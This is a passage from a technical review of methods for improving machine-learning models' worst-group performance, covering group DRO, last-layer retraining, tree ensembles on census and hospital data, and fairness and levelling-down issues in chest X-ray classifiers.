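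Group DRO's Waterbirds score of 78.6% is far below the 91.4% in the original study, and close to the 76.9% reported there with a weak penalty on large parameters. Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate, batch size and group-weight step size, but their list of tuned settings includes neither that penalty nor the adjustment for group size. The benchmark may therefore understate how well group DRO can perform on small datasets.

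### Where rebalancing helps

Yang and colleagues next tested whether balancing matters more for a network's features or for its final classifier. They trained each part in the ordinary way or on balanced data, and averaged the changes in worst-group accuracy by the kind of shift:

| Part balanced | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Unseen attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
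| Features | −0.3 points | +1.1 points | −0.2 points | −0.4 points |
| Final classifier | +8.1 points | 0.0 points | +11.9 points | −0.4 points |

Features from ordinary training were good enough for spurious correlations and class imbalance, and the classifier needed correcting, as expected from the argument for last-layer retraining. Balancing the classifier had no effect on attribute imbalance, and the researchers conclude that better features are needed there.

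That conclusion may be too strong. Without group labels, "balanced" means balanced by class, which cannot help if the classes are already equal in size, as they are in MultiNLI, ImageNetBG and Living17. On ImageNetBG and Living17, reweighting by class is the same as average-loss training and gave identical scores. Group DRO's results on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR show that training can address attribute imbalance when labels identify the groups.

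For unseen attributes, no weighting can add the examples that the training data lacks, and the choice of pretrained network made more difference. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, pretrained on 1.2 million, 14 million and 3.6 billion images. With average-loss training and group labels for choosing settings, worst-group accuracy was 20%, 48% and 50% respectively on NICO++, and 51.2%, 69.9% and 82.7% on Waterbirds.

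But more pretraining data did not always help. A CLIP image encoder pretrained on 2.3 billion captioned images reached only 39.6% on Waterbirds. The starting point mattered less after refitting the last layer, when the three versions above reached 80.4%, 87.2% and 87.5%.

On CivilComments without group labels, BERT's worst-group accuracy with average-loss training was 65.6%, compared with 51.8% for a compressed version with 40% fewer parameters. After last-layer retraining, BERT scored 62.4% and the compressed version 61.8%. The larger model's features were therefore hardly better for the worst group, although the compression method could also have affected the result.

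### Choosing a model without group labels

Developers have to decide which settings to use and when to stop training. Sagawa and colleagues' experiments showed how much these choices matter, but developers can use worst-group accuracy to make them only if the validation data has group labels.

Overall accuracy is a poor replacement for worst-group accuracy in deciding when to stop training, because it can hide failures on a small class. Yang and colleagues compared different stopping rules on six datasets with stopping at the point that gave the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. Choosing by overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.0 points on average, while choosing by worst-class accuracy, which needs only class labels, lowered it by 1.8. The difference was greatest on CheXpert, where about 90% of the images belong to one class and the losses were 30.9 and 0.4 points.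 Over all 12 datasets, the average losses were 10.2 and 2.4 points.

Worst-class accuracy works less well when a small group is part of a larger class. In CelebA, only 6% of blond people are men. If a model recognises 90% of blond women and 40% of blond men, its accuracy on the blond class is 87.0%. Doubling its accuracy on blond men to 80% raises the class figure only to 89.4%, so the rule might easily miss a large improvement.

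The benchmark's results fit this example. Yang and colleagues report that removing group labels from the validation data lowered performance by less than two points on average. But group DRO, trained with classes as its groups in both cases, fell from 78.5% to 68.3% on CelebA and from 69.5% to 61.5% on CivilComments. Group labels for the validation set can therefore be valuable even if labelling the whole training set is too expensive.

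### High worst-group accuracy with low precision

When the groups combine an attribute with a class, worst-group accuracy does not show how far a user can trust a particular prediction. Precision does, because it is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{true positives}}{\text{true positives}+\text{false positives}}$$

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 photographs, 150 show blond people. One model finds 120 of the 150 and wrongly labels 17 others as blond, so its precision is 120/137, or 88%. A second model, which applies the label more readily, finds 141 but wrongly labels 68 others, so its precision is 141/209, or 67%. The second model misses 9 blond people instead of 30, but about a third of its "blond" predictions are wrong. A small rise in false positives lowers precision more when the class is rarer.

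Yang and colleagues found this pattern on several datasets. These results are from the experiments with group labels, and worst-case precision is the lower of the two classes' precision:

| Dataset and method | Worst-group accuracy | Worst-case precision | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, average loss | 62.6% | 76.4% | 95.1% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.0% | 61.5% | 91.4% |
| CheXpert, average loss | 50.2% | 37.6% | 86.9% |
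| CheXpert, group DRO | 74.5% | 28.3% | 78.9% |

The models' confidence also became less reliable. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 3.3 to 8.0 percentage points on CelebA, and from 8.6 to 21.1 on CheXpert. Giving a rare class extra weight has this effect because it trains the model as though that class were more common than it is.

The trade-off between worst-group accuracy and precision does not appear everywhere, although the researchers call it fundamental. On Waterbirds, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 91.0% and worst-case precision from 60.7% to 77.5%. Reporting both measures helps distinguish a model that relies more on core features, which can improve on both, from one that merely predicts the rare class more often, which will raise worst-group accuracy but lower precision.

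### Ensembles of prototypes

To and colleagues developed last-layer retraining further in 2025. Their method also freezes a network trained on average loss, but it replaces the last layer with 15 small classifiers. Each one has a prototype for every class, which is a point in the space of the network's features, and it favours the class whose prototype is closest. If $d_k$ is the scaled distance from an image's features to the prototype of class $k$, the probability of class $y$ is

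$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-d_y}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k}}$$

With two classes at distances of 1 and 2, the closer one gets a probability of 73%. The final prediction averages the probabilities from all 15 classifiers.

To make the classifiers differ, each one trains on a different random, balanced part of the validation data, and a penalty pushes the prototypes for the same class to point in different directions. The hope is that different prototypes will cover different groups, such as waterbirds on land, without group labels.

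Without group labels, the ensemble did better than DFR on all seven datasets where To and colleagues compare them using the same kind of base network. Its mean worst-group accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 69.2% for DFR. On CelebA, the scores were 81.9% and 73.7%.

Some of their best results also depend on a better base network, which they trained for longer and with more varied images. Over nine datasets, mean worst-group accuracy was 60.0% for the benchmark's networks trained to minimize average loss, 67.7% for the improved networks and 75.6% after adding the ensemble. CheXpert accounted for about half of the gain from the improved networks. On the other eight datasets, the improved networks added about four points on average and the ensemble added almost nine.

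The ensemble also helped on data with unseen attributes, where rebalancing had not. On NICO++, worst-group accuracy rose from 33.3% to 50.0% with the improved network. This gain is less certain than it looks because the worst group probably had only a few test images. The intended group size was 50, but no whole number of correct predictions out of 50 gives 33.3%.

Diversity explains only part of the improvement. In tests on four datasets, using 15 prototypes per class instead of one raised worst-group accuracy by a relative 3.7%, or about three percentage points for a model at 80%. Using more than 15 brought no further gain. To and colleagues have no theory of why diverse prototypes help.

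With group labels, they compare the ensemble with published results for other methods, including group-aware priors, a 2024 method that also trains on labelled validation data:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% | 77.7% |
| DFR | 92.9% | 88.3% | 70.1% | 74.7% |
| Group-aware priors | 93.8% | 90.2% | not reported | 77.8% |
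| Prototype ensemble | 94.1% | 90.3% | 70.8% | 75.3% |

On these figures, group DRO is no longer the best method on any of the four datasets, but it is within three points of the best on all of them. The margins on CelebA and CivilComments are smaller than the uncertainty in group DRO's results, which is about two points. The bigger practical difference is that group DRO needs group labels for the whole training set, while the other three methods need them only for a validation set.

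### When the minority is almost absent

The validation sets in these comparisons usually contain enough minority examples to choose or refit a model. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (April 2026) compares image classifiers in a harder setting, where data is scarce, the spurious correlation is extremely strong, and the minority is almost as rare in the validation data as in the training data.

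The study compares group DRO and DFR with three methods that use explanations of a model's decisions. The explanation-based methods generally did better, and counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. This method looks for a small change to an image that reverses the model's prediction. For example, adding snow behind a dog might make the model predict "wolf", even though the picture still shows a dog. Adding such pictures to the training data weakens the model's link between snow and wolves, without the developer needing group labels.

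Two features of the study call for caution about the ranking. The researchers applied group DRO to a model that had already learned the spurious attribute, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also led the work that introduced counterfactual knowledge distillation.

Every method except counterfactual knowledge distillation needed group labels, so the researchers tested the others with both true and estimated labels. To estimate the labels, they mapped which parts of each image had influenced the model, then sorted the maps into clusters. This worked poorly when the features were complex or the minority group was very small.

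Choosing settings was unreliable too. If the validation data contains five minority images, a single image changes the group's accuracy by 20 points, so a worse model can easily score higher by chance. Worst-class accuracy helps little, because nearly every example in each class comes from the majority. A developer therefore needs more minority examples even to tell which training method has worked.

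## Census, lending and hospital records

Most of the evidence so far comes from photographs and text, where a background or a single word can mislead a model. Decisions about people often rely on tables instead, with one row per person and columns such as age, occupation and blood pressure. In studies of such tables, a group is usually everyone who shares a recorded attribute, such as race or sex, regardless of label. Two large studies of such data found that robust training seldom improved on ordinary training. One compares flexible models with simpler ones, and the other compares joint with separate training. Neither retrains a model on a changing user base.

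### Boosted trees

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022), in *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, compared 17 kinds of model in more than 340,000 configurations. They focused mainly on tree ensembles, which were then the leading models for tabular data but were missing from earlier comparisons of robust methods.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone is over 40, and everyone with the same answers gets the same prediction. Gradient boosting, the method behind XGBoost and LightGBM, adds up many such trees. Training starts with one prediction for everyone, then repeatedly fits a tree to the remaining errors and adds a fraction $\eta$ of its output. Each step is $F_m(x)=F_{m-1}(x)+\eta\,h_m(x)$, where $h_m$ is the newest tree. If the model predicts an income of $40,000 for someone who earns $60,000, and the next tree estimates the error at $15,000, then $\eta=0.1$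 moves the prediction to $41,500. These models are very flexible. A tree with eight levels of questions has up to 256 end points, so 512 trees have up to 131,072 adjustable values. With enough trees, the model can fit every training example whose inputs are unique. A tree can also split on sex first and then use different cut-offs for men and women, which solves the problem of the lender with a single cut-off.

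### Trees and robust networks on eight datasets

The eight datasets cover income, health insurance, diabetes, university grades, reoffending, credit risk and local crime rates. Two yes-or-no attributes, usually race and sex, divide each dataset into four groups. The tree ensembles minimised average loss, and the robust methods trained neural networks. The table shows each method's highest worst-group accuracy across all its settings.

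| Dataset | Rows | Logistic regression | Network, average loss | Network, group DRO | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (ACS) | 499,350 | 78.5% | 79.1% | 78.3% | 79.6% |
| Public health insurance (ACS) | 341,487 | 71.8% | 73.8% | 71.8% | 74.4% |
| Diabetes (BRFSS) | 175,745 | 84.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 86.8% |
| University grades (LARC) | 169,032 | 72.0% | 72.1% | 70.2% | 73.6% |
| Income (Adult) | 48,845 | 80.8% | 81.4% | 80.7% | 83.6% |
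| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 7,215 | 64.4% | 71.5% | 68.2% | 71.1% |
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 75.4% | 78.7% | 81.6% | 83.6% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 72.7% | 75.0% | 78.9% | 81.8% |

XGBoost did better than group DRO on all eight datasets, by 1.3 to 3.4 points. Group DRO did not consistently improve the neural network. The network's worst-group accuracy averaged 76.9% across the datasets with group DRO and 77.1% when trained on average loss. DRO without group labels did much worse on some datasets. Its chi-square version reached only 64.1% on the larger income dataset and 61.0% on university grades.

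A tree ensemble had or tied for the highest worst-group accuracy on six datasets. On Adult, boosted trees with a fairness constraint reached 84.5%, compared with 83.7% for LightGBM. On COMPAS, a network with a penalty on variation in its losses reached 72.9%, compared with 71.8% for LightGBM.

Taking each method's best result favours methods with more settings to try. Gardner and colleagues tried 8 settings for logistic regression, 405 for the ordinary network, 1,620 for group DRO and 1,944 for XGBoost. This matters most on the small datasets. The German Credit test set has 100 people in four groups, so one person can change a group's accuracy by several percentage points. But the number of settings cannot explain XGBoost's lead over group DRO, which had nearly as many.

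XGBoost also needed little tuning on most of the large datasets. With default settings, its worst-group accuracy was within one point of the tuned result on four of the five largest, and it beat the best group DRO configuration on all four. The default settings were 3.5 points worse than the tuned ones on the fifth, the diabetes data, and between 5.7 and 26.8 points worse on the three smallest datasets. On the larger income dataset, the full hyperparameter search took one day on a CPU for XGBoost and 58 days of GPU time for chi-square DRO.

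At a given overall accuracy, the trees' accuracy gaps were about as small as those of the best robust methods, and sometimes smaller. On the five largest datasets, default XGBoost was only 2.0 to 6.0 points less accurate on the worst group than overall, so there was little gap to close. On Waterbirds, the difference under average-loss training was 33 points.

Overall accuracy also predicted worst-group accuracy well, with a median correlation of 0.87 across datasets and methods. It was a poor predictor in the comparison of 20 training methods, probably because many of those groups combined an attribute with a label. Choosing models by CVaR, a robust measure, worked less well. It significantly lowered the worst-group accuracy of the chi-square and group DRO networks but hardly affected the trees.

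### Flexibility and small groups

Boosted trees and neural networks, the two flexible kinds of model, had higher worst-group accuracy than logistic regression on every dataset. On the five largest, XGBoost's advantage was between 1.1 and 2.8 points. This is good evidence against a general claim that flexibility harms minorities. It is consistent with the widening experiment, where the harm appeared when reweighted networks fitted every training example and a spurious attribute was easier to use than the core feature, because a tuned tree ensemble need not fit every example. Gardner and colleagues could not tell whether the trees did well because of their form or because an ensemble combines many of them.

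A more accurate model can leave a group worse off. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. A machine-learning model could affect racial groups unequally because it is flexible enough to find more detailed relations between finances and default, or because it infers race from other information. In a summary for VoxEU, they conclude that flexibility was the main source of the unequal effects. These effects appeared in the interest rates offered to borrowers, but machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups in decisions about who got a mortgage.

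For example, a simple model might estimate that two borrowers each have a 5% risk of default, while a flexible model correctly estimates 2% for one and 8% for the other. The second borrower now pays more, and so does any group made up mostly of such borrowers. Worst-group accuracy does not measure this harm.

### Predicting deaths, long stays and readmissions

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, studied five prediction tasks. Three used the records of 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals to predict, at admission, whether a patient would die in hospital, stay at least a week or return within 30 days. The other two used data from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict deaths among 21,139 patients in Boston and 30,680 across the United States. The researchers divided patients by age, by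 sex, and by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time.

They compared ordinary training on everyone's data with four alternatives:

- **Separate models:** each group gets its own model, trained only on its own patients.
- **Balanced sampling:** each training batch has equal numbers from every group.
- **Worst-case selection:** the developer chooses settings and stopping times by results on the worst group.
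- **DRO:** five versions of group DRO, which differ in how they compare groups.

One measure was the AUC, the probability that the model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random patient who survived. Another was calibration error, the average difference between predicted risk and estimated actual risk. A third was the loss itself.

The ordinary model predicted deaths at Stanford with an AUC of 0.827. White patients had the lowest AUC of any racial or ethnic group, at 0.80, even though they made up just over half of the total. The calibration error was 0.65 percentage points for Black patients, compared with 0.27 overall.

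These were the main improvements for particular groups on this task:

| Method | Group | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampling | Black patients | Calibration error down 0.35 points |
| Separate models | Aged 18–29 | Calibration error down 0.30 points |
| Separate models | Aged 30–44 | Calibration error down 0.27 points |
| Worst-case selection by AUC | Women | AUC up 0.007 |
| Worst-case selection by AUC | Other race or ethnicity | AUC up 0.013 |
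| DRO | Aged 75–89 | Calibration error down 0.37 points |

Each of these improvements has a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, but there were 234 comparisons across six alternatives (counting two selection rules each for ordinary training and DRO), 13 groups and three measures. If no alternative really differed from ordinary training, about six comparisons would still show an improvement by chance. This is only a rough guide because the comparisons are not independent, but it makes any single improvement hard to trust. Selecting models by worst-case AUC also made overall calibration worse.

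The alternatives to ordinary training helped even less on the other tasks. In predicting long hospital stays, some improved overall calibration but did not lower the loss, and none helped with predicting readmissions. In predicting deaths in intensive care, ordinary training did best overall and for every group.

Separate models therefore did little to help, which suggests that joint training was not amplifying disparities much. Their drawback is that each model learns from fewer patients. Pfohl and colleagues list only 873 patients aged 18 to 29 in the Boston data, of whom about 49 died. A quarter of patients were reserved for testing, so even measuring performance on this group is difficult.

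DRO usually did worse than the simpler alternatives. The comparison may understate its potential. The researchers tuned when to stop training, but they reused the network size, learning rate and dropout that had suited ordinary training, whereas group DRO on photographs needed much stronger regularisation or early stopping. They note that robust methods might help more with smaller datasets, simpler models or extremely rare groups.

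### When a high loss means a hard problem

Groups in hospital data can have different losses even if the model makes the best possible use of every record. At Stanford, 4.08% of patients aged 75 to 89 died in hospital, compared with 0.61% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that gives everyone in a group the same risk $p$, equal to the group's death rate, has an expected loss of

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

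This is 0.170 for the older patients and 0.037 for the younger ones. Cutting the older group's loss by three-quarters would still leave it above 0.037. Group DRO would therefore keep most of its weight on the older patients, to the detriment of the younger ones, whether or not predictions for the older group could improve.

The results fit this explanation. When the groups were age ranges, DRO raised the loss and calibration error, particularly for younger patients. The version that subtracts $H(p)$ from each group's loss harmed performance least, and the version that compares groups by AUC harmed it most, so changing the measure used to compare groups is not enough to solve the problem.

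If a group's outcomes depend on something missing from the records, reweighting cannot supply it. Pfohl and colleagues recommend collecting data from more patients in the group, or recording more information that helps predict the outcome.

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove that average-loss training can already be optimal for the worst group. The proof needs two conditions. The inputs must reveal each person's group, and the model must be flexible enough to combine any two predictors $f$ and $g$ using a group indicator $h$, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else:

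$$e(x)=h(x)f(x)+\big(1-h(x)\big)g(x)$$

Suppose average-loss training produced the model $g$ with the lowest average loss, but $g$ was not the best possible model for some group. Replacing $g$'s predictions for only that group with those of the group's best predictor $f$ would lower the average loss, which is a contradiction. Decision trees without a depth limit meet the second condition, because they can split on the group first.

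The theorem concerns loss on the training data, so memorisation could still harm a small group on new data. Singh and colleagues expect this harm to be less severe for tables with few columns. In their experiments, which included decision trees trained for the worst group, average-loss training matched worst-group training on new data too.

The theorem may also explain why photographs gave different results. The group "waterbirds on land" is defined partly by the label, so a model cannot identify the group without already recognising the bird. In tabular data, race and sex are often columns, so a model can read them directly.

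### Patients with different tests

Groups of patients can be missing different information because doctors order different tests. In November 2026, Konti, Tschand and colleagues proposed a version of group DRO for this case in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, grouping patients who have had the same tests. As in Słowik and Bottou's proposal, they subtract a constant from each group's loss and minimise the largest difference. Their constant is the lowest loss a model could achieve for that group using its available tests, and they call the difference the excess loss. To estimate the constant, they train separate models on part of each group's data and measure their loss on the rest. They then lower the estimate by a margin for uncertainty, since an estimate that is too high would understate how much the group's loss could be reduced.

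They tested the idea on simulated patients, for whom they could calculate each group's best achievable loss. The largest group had only very noisy tests and a best loss of 1.01, barely better than the 1.10 from guessing. The rarest group had accurate tests and a best loss of 0.15. Group DRO concentrated on the largest group, although its loss was already within 0.02 of its best, and left the rarest group's loss 0.51 above its best. Using excess loss instead reduced the worst group's gap to 0.39, although results varied considerably between runs. The improvement was clearer when the groups had no tests in common, with the gap falling from 0.27 to 0.12.

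On real patient data, plain group DRO was often as good as excess-loss training, which subtracts each group's estimated best loss. One task was predicting cardiovascular disease in 17,005 US adults, some of whom had only answered a questionnaire, while others also had body measurements or blood tests. With the same network, worst-group accuracy was 60.2% for average-loss training, 65.8% for group DRO and 64.3% for excess loss. Separate models for each group reached 60.8%. The groups' estimated best losses were similar, so subtracting them could not change much. Group DRO did better still, at 66.5%, when it used only the questionnaire items that everyone had answered.

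In a second dataset of 920 heart patients from four hospitals, all three objectives gave results between 74.5% and 75.0%. The smallest hospital had only 123 patients, too few to estimate its lowest achievable loss reliably. Training on excess loss should therefore help most when groups differ widely in how informative their tests are and each group has enough patients to measure that difference.

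### Newer models for tables

Gardner and colleagues could not apply their robust losses to tree models, because the available methods required a model whose output changes smoothly with its parameters. Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M²FGB*, have since built a worst-group term into gradient boosting. *OT-FairBoost* (2026) instead adds a penalty to LightGBM for differences between groups' predictions.

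TabPFN is a transformer neural network pretrained for tabular data. According to *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (2026), it has outperformed carefully tuned tree ensembles on tables with fewer than 10,000 training examples.

Making such models treat groups alike can reduce their accuracy. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), compared with TabPFN, four versions of a fairness-trained model reduced differences between groups in the rate of positive predictions by 46% to 89%, but also lowered accuracy by 5.0% to 10.7%.

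Training for worst-group accuracy worked better in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026). Across five benchmarks, TabPFN's worst-group accuracy averaged 47.9% before fine-tuning and 48.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Two robust versions raised it to 72.6% and 69.3%, and raised mean accuracy across groups by more than five points. Robust training can help a great deal on tabular data when ordinary training leaves one group far behind, but such large gaps were rare in the earlier census and hospital studies.

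## Chest X-rays and other medical images

The hospital studies divided patients by age, sex and race, which hospitals routinely record. With medical images, the patients a model fails may share a trait that nobody recorded, such as an early stage of disease or a piece of equipment in the picture. Robust training can then protect the wrong groups. The studies below test this training, and one also compares joint with separate models. None of them examines model size or retrains a model on a changing user base.

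### Chest drains and untreated patients

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, can be life-threatening until doctors treat it, usually with a tube called a chest drain. Many X-rays that show a collapsed lung were taken after treatment, so the drain is a spurious attribute correlated with the diagnosis.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the collapsed-lung images.

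The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. At a threshold that gave false alarms on half of the images without a collapsed lung, the network missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without. The overall score therefore mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed.

When the network reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time if the patient had a drain and 60% if not. Some of that difference would appear with any detector, because collapsed lungs are more common among patients with drains. Radiologists can also miss small, untreated collapses, and the researchers acknowledge that this may exaggerate the effect of the drains.

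Hidden stratification occurs when one label covers several kinds of case and the model does badly on some of them. It can occur without a spurious attribute. For example, a hip-fracture detector with an AUC of 0.994 found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones.

Such groups are hard to find. Doctors can label every subtype they think of in advance, or look for patterns in a model's errors, but both take a lot of expert time. The researchers also tried clustering images automatically by the network's features. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the images in a high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in a low-error cluster. On X-rays of bones and joints, the clusters did not separate the known subtypes. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering can fail because training tends to remove irrelevant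 variation between images from a network's features, which may then not reveal groups that differ in this way.

More detailed labels might prevent the problem. Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a commercial product trained to detect 124 findings, including drains. Its AUC for an ordinary collapsed lung was 0.981, and its performance on images without drains was no more than 0.05 worse, the margin the researchers had chosen. However, only 65 of these cases had no drain, and the test images came from the same population as the training data. The corresponding author works for the company that makes the product. The study did not include a version trained on fewer labels for comparison, so it cannot show that the detailed labels were responsible for these results.

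### Which groups to use in training

Group DRO needs training data divided into groups, and the groups in hospital records may have little to do with a model's failures. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Balancing the training data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that men and women differed in how often their images showed chest drains and heart-monitor wires. Once they balanced the test images for these objects, the model performed equally well for both sexes.

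Alloula and colleagues created a similar situation in which they knew the cause. The task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and the spurious attribute was a pacemaker. They chose 3,225 X-rays so that the pacemaker predicted the diagnosis for 95% of patients of one sex and 80% of the other. A model that relied only on pacemakers would therefore have a 15-point accuracy gap between the sexes, even though sex has no direct effect on its predictions. In the test set, all eight combinations of sex, pacemaker and diagnosis were equally common. With average-loss training, accuracy fell from 89.8% on validation data with the shortcut to 65.9% on this test set.

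The researchers created the same pattern in images of handwritten digits, CelebA photographs and online comments. They trained models using up to 15 different definitions of the groups. The table shows results averaged over the four datasets and two methods, group DRO and resampling. Each dataset has two groups that correspond to the sexes in the X-ray data, and the accuracy shown is for whichever of the two has the lower accuracy.

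| Groups used in training | Worst-group accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (average loss) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Random groups | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Sex, or its equivalent | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Sex and diagnosis | 69.9% | 7.4 points |
| Pacemaker and diagnosis | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Sex, pacemaker and diagnosis | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

The best choice of groups raised worst-group accuracy by almost nine points, and the worst choice lowered it by about one. The standard deviations are around two points, so the gain is much clearer than the loss.

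Men and women each make up half of the X-ray training data, so resampling by sex leaves the data unchanged. Resampling by pacemaker and diagnosis raises the share of images for which the pacemaker shortcut gives the wrong diagnosis from 12.5% to 50%. But four-fifths of those images come from one sex, so the shortcut still helps for one sex and misleads for the other. Resampling by all eight combinations of sex, pacemaker and diagnosis removes this imbalance too.

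Alloula and colleagues measure how far the reweighted training data remains from the balanced test data. If $p_c$ is the share of combination $c$, the figures they report match

$$D=\sum_{c=1}^{8}\frac{1}{8}\,\ln\frac{1/8}{p_c}$$

(The paper's formula reverses the two distributions.) The distance is 0.527 for the original data and is the same when training uses sex alone. It falls to 0.113 with pacemaker and diagnosis, and to zero with all three attributes. Across the groupings, a smaller distance was associated with better test performance, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97 in absolute value.

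The groups did not have to be exact. Splitting the useful groups into smaller ones made almost no difference. When the researchers added errors to half of the pacemaker-and-diagnosis group labels, worst-group accuracy was still 74.1%.

A performance gap between two groups is therefore not a sufficient reason to train on those groups. Alloula and colleagues advise developers to look for the cause first, and suggest that doing nothing may be better if the available attributes have no known connection to the problem. But developers rarely know the cause, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have.

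### Levelling down

Even with the right groups, a method that aims for equality can leave patients worse off. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have a disease, and a developer is choosing between four detectors:

| Detector | Cases found in group 1 | Cases found in group 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Less sensitive for group 1 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Less sensitive for everyone | 75 | 75 | 0 |
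| Trained on more data from group 2 | 91 | 85 | 6 |

The second detector misses 10 more cases than the original and finds none that the original missed. The third misses 20 more, including five in the group that equal treatment was supposed to help. A developer who measures only the difference between groups would rate both as perfect and the fourth, which is better for everyone, as worse.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) explains why developers end up with models like the second. They require equal results across groups and then pick the most accurate model that meets the requirement. Often the easiest way to meet it is to make the better-served group worse off. This can happen only if the model is flexible enough to treat the groups differently.

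Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, explain why flexible networks can end up like the third detector. They divide each group's error on new data into label noise $N$, bias $B$ (the error from systematic limits of the model) and variance $V$ (the error from learning on one particular sample). The gap between groups A and B is then

$$\big|(N_A+B_A+V_A)-(N_B+B_B+V_B)\big|$$

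Zietlow and colleagues argue that noise and bias are close to zero for a network that fits every training example, so the gap between groups A and B comes mainly from the difference in their variances, $|V_A-V_B|$. As with group DRO, a rule based on training errors has no effect once those errors are all zero. But almost anything that damages the network can narrow the gap, because predictions that ignore the image have the same error rates in every group.

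On the CelebA face photographs, every existing fairness method tested lowered accuracy for the sex that the model classified less accurately, averaged over 13 attributes such as wearing glasses. The paper's own method, which adds synthetic faces to the training data, raised it. When the photographs were grouped by both sex and label, a version of this method that concentrated on the worst group raised that group's accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%.

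### Fairness methods on medical images

*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) found the same kind of levelling down on two large X-ray collections. The models predicted a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any finding, and the groups were defined by age, sex, or race and ethnicity.

Three of the methods penalized differences between groups in the model's scores for patients with the same diagnosis. As the researchers increased the penalty, the groups' error rates became equal, but AUC and calibration became much worse. The only improvement for any group was in finding more cases, and that came with more false alarms.

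Group DRO and two methods that do not need group labels are meant to improve results for the worst-performing group. None did significantly better than ordinary training on equal numbers of images from each group. Separate models for each group did no better either, and did worse in some comparisons, so there is little sign that joint training harmed any group.

A later study also found little benefit. *Hybrid Vision Transformer-GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six approaches, including two that alter X-rays to obscure attributes such as age and sex. The spread of AUC between groups did not differ significantly across the approaches, but worst-group AUC did. One of the altering methods had the lowest worst-group AUC, a harm that the spread alone would not have shown. The other did about as well as using the original images.

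These results are a good reason to judge models by how they perform on their worst group. By that standard, the second detector in the table is no better than the original, the third is worse, and the fourth is the best. Zhang and colleagues add that a developer with the best possible model for the worst group can always equalise results later by making it worse for the other groups, but that it is much harder to start with a model that performs equally across groups and make it the best possible one for the worst group. Equalising error rates can also change the level of risk at which a model recommends treatment, so that level no longer matches clinical guidelines.

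The original detector and the second rank equally under the worst-group standard, so Zhang and colleagues also recommend rejecting any model that could improve for one group without getting worse for another. The ranking also depends on how performance is measured. A detector that reports disease in every patient finds all the cases in both groups, so developers have to count false alarms as well.

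*OxEnsemble* (2025) warns that levelling down can be fatal for patients and recommends setting a minimum performance level for the worst-served groups. In the example, only the fourth detector would meet a requirement to find at least 85 of the 100 cases in each group.

### When unequal accuracy is expected

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal accuracy across groups may not be achievable even with perfect training. The best possible model can do worse on some groups because more of their members have inputs that leave the diagnosis uncertain, as with older patients in the hospital records.

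Suppose this model is right about 95% of clear scans and 60% of ambiguous ones, in both groups. If 10% of one group's scans and 40% of the other's are ambiguous, its accuracy is 91.5% for the first group and 81% for the second. No better model exists for either group, so the only way to equalise accuracy is to make more mistakes on the first. The gap can still reflect an injustice, such as the second group having less access to health care, but a different training method cannot raise that group's accuracy.

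To check for this, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to resemble a group $a$ in some respect, such as the mix of scans, and compare the results. For a performance measure $m$ and weights $w$ that average 1, the remaining difference is

$$T_a=\mathbb{E}[m\mid A=a]-\mathbb{E}[w\,m]$$

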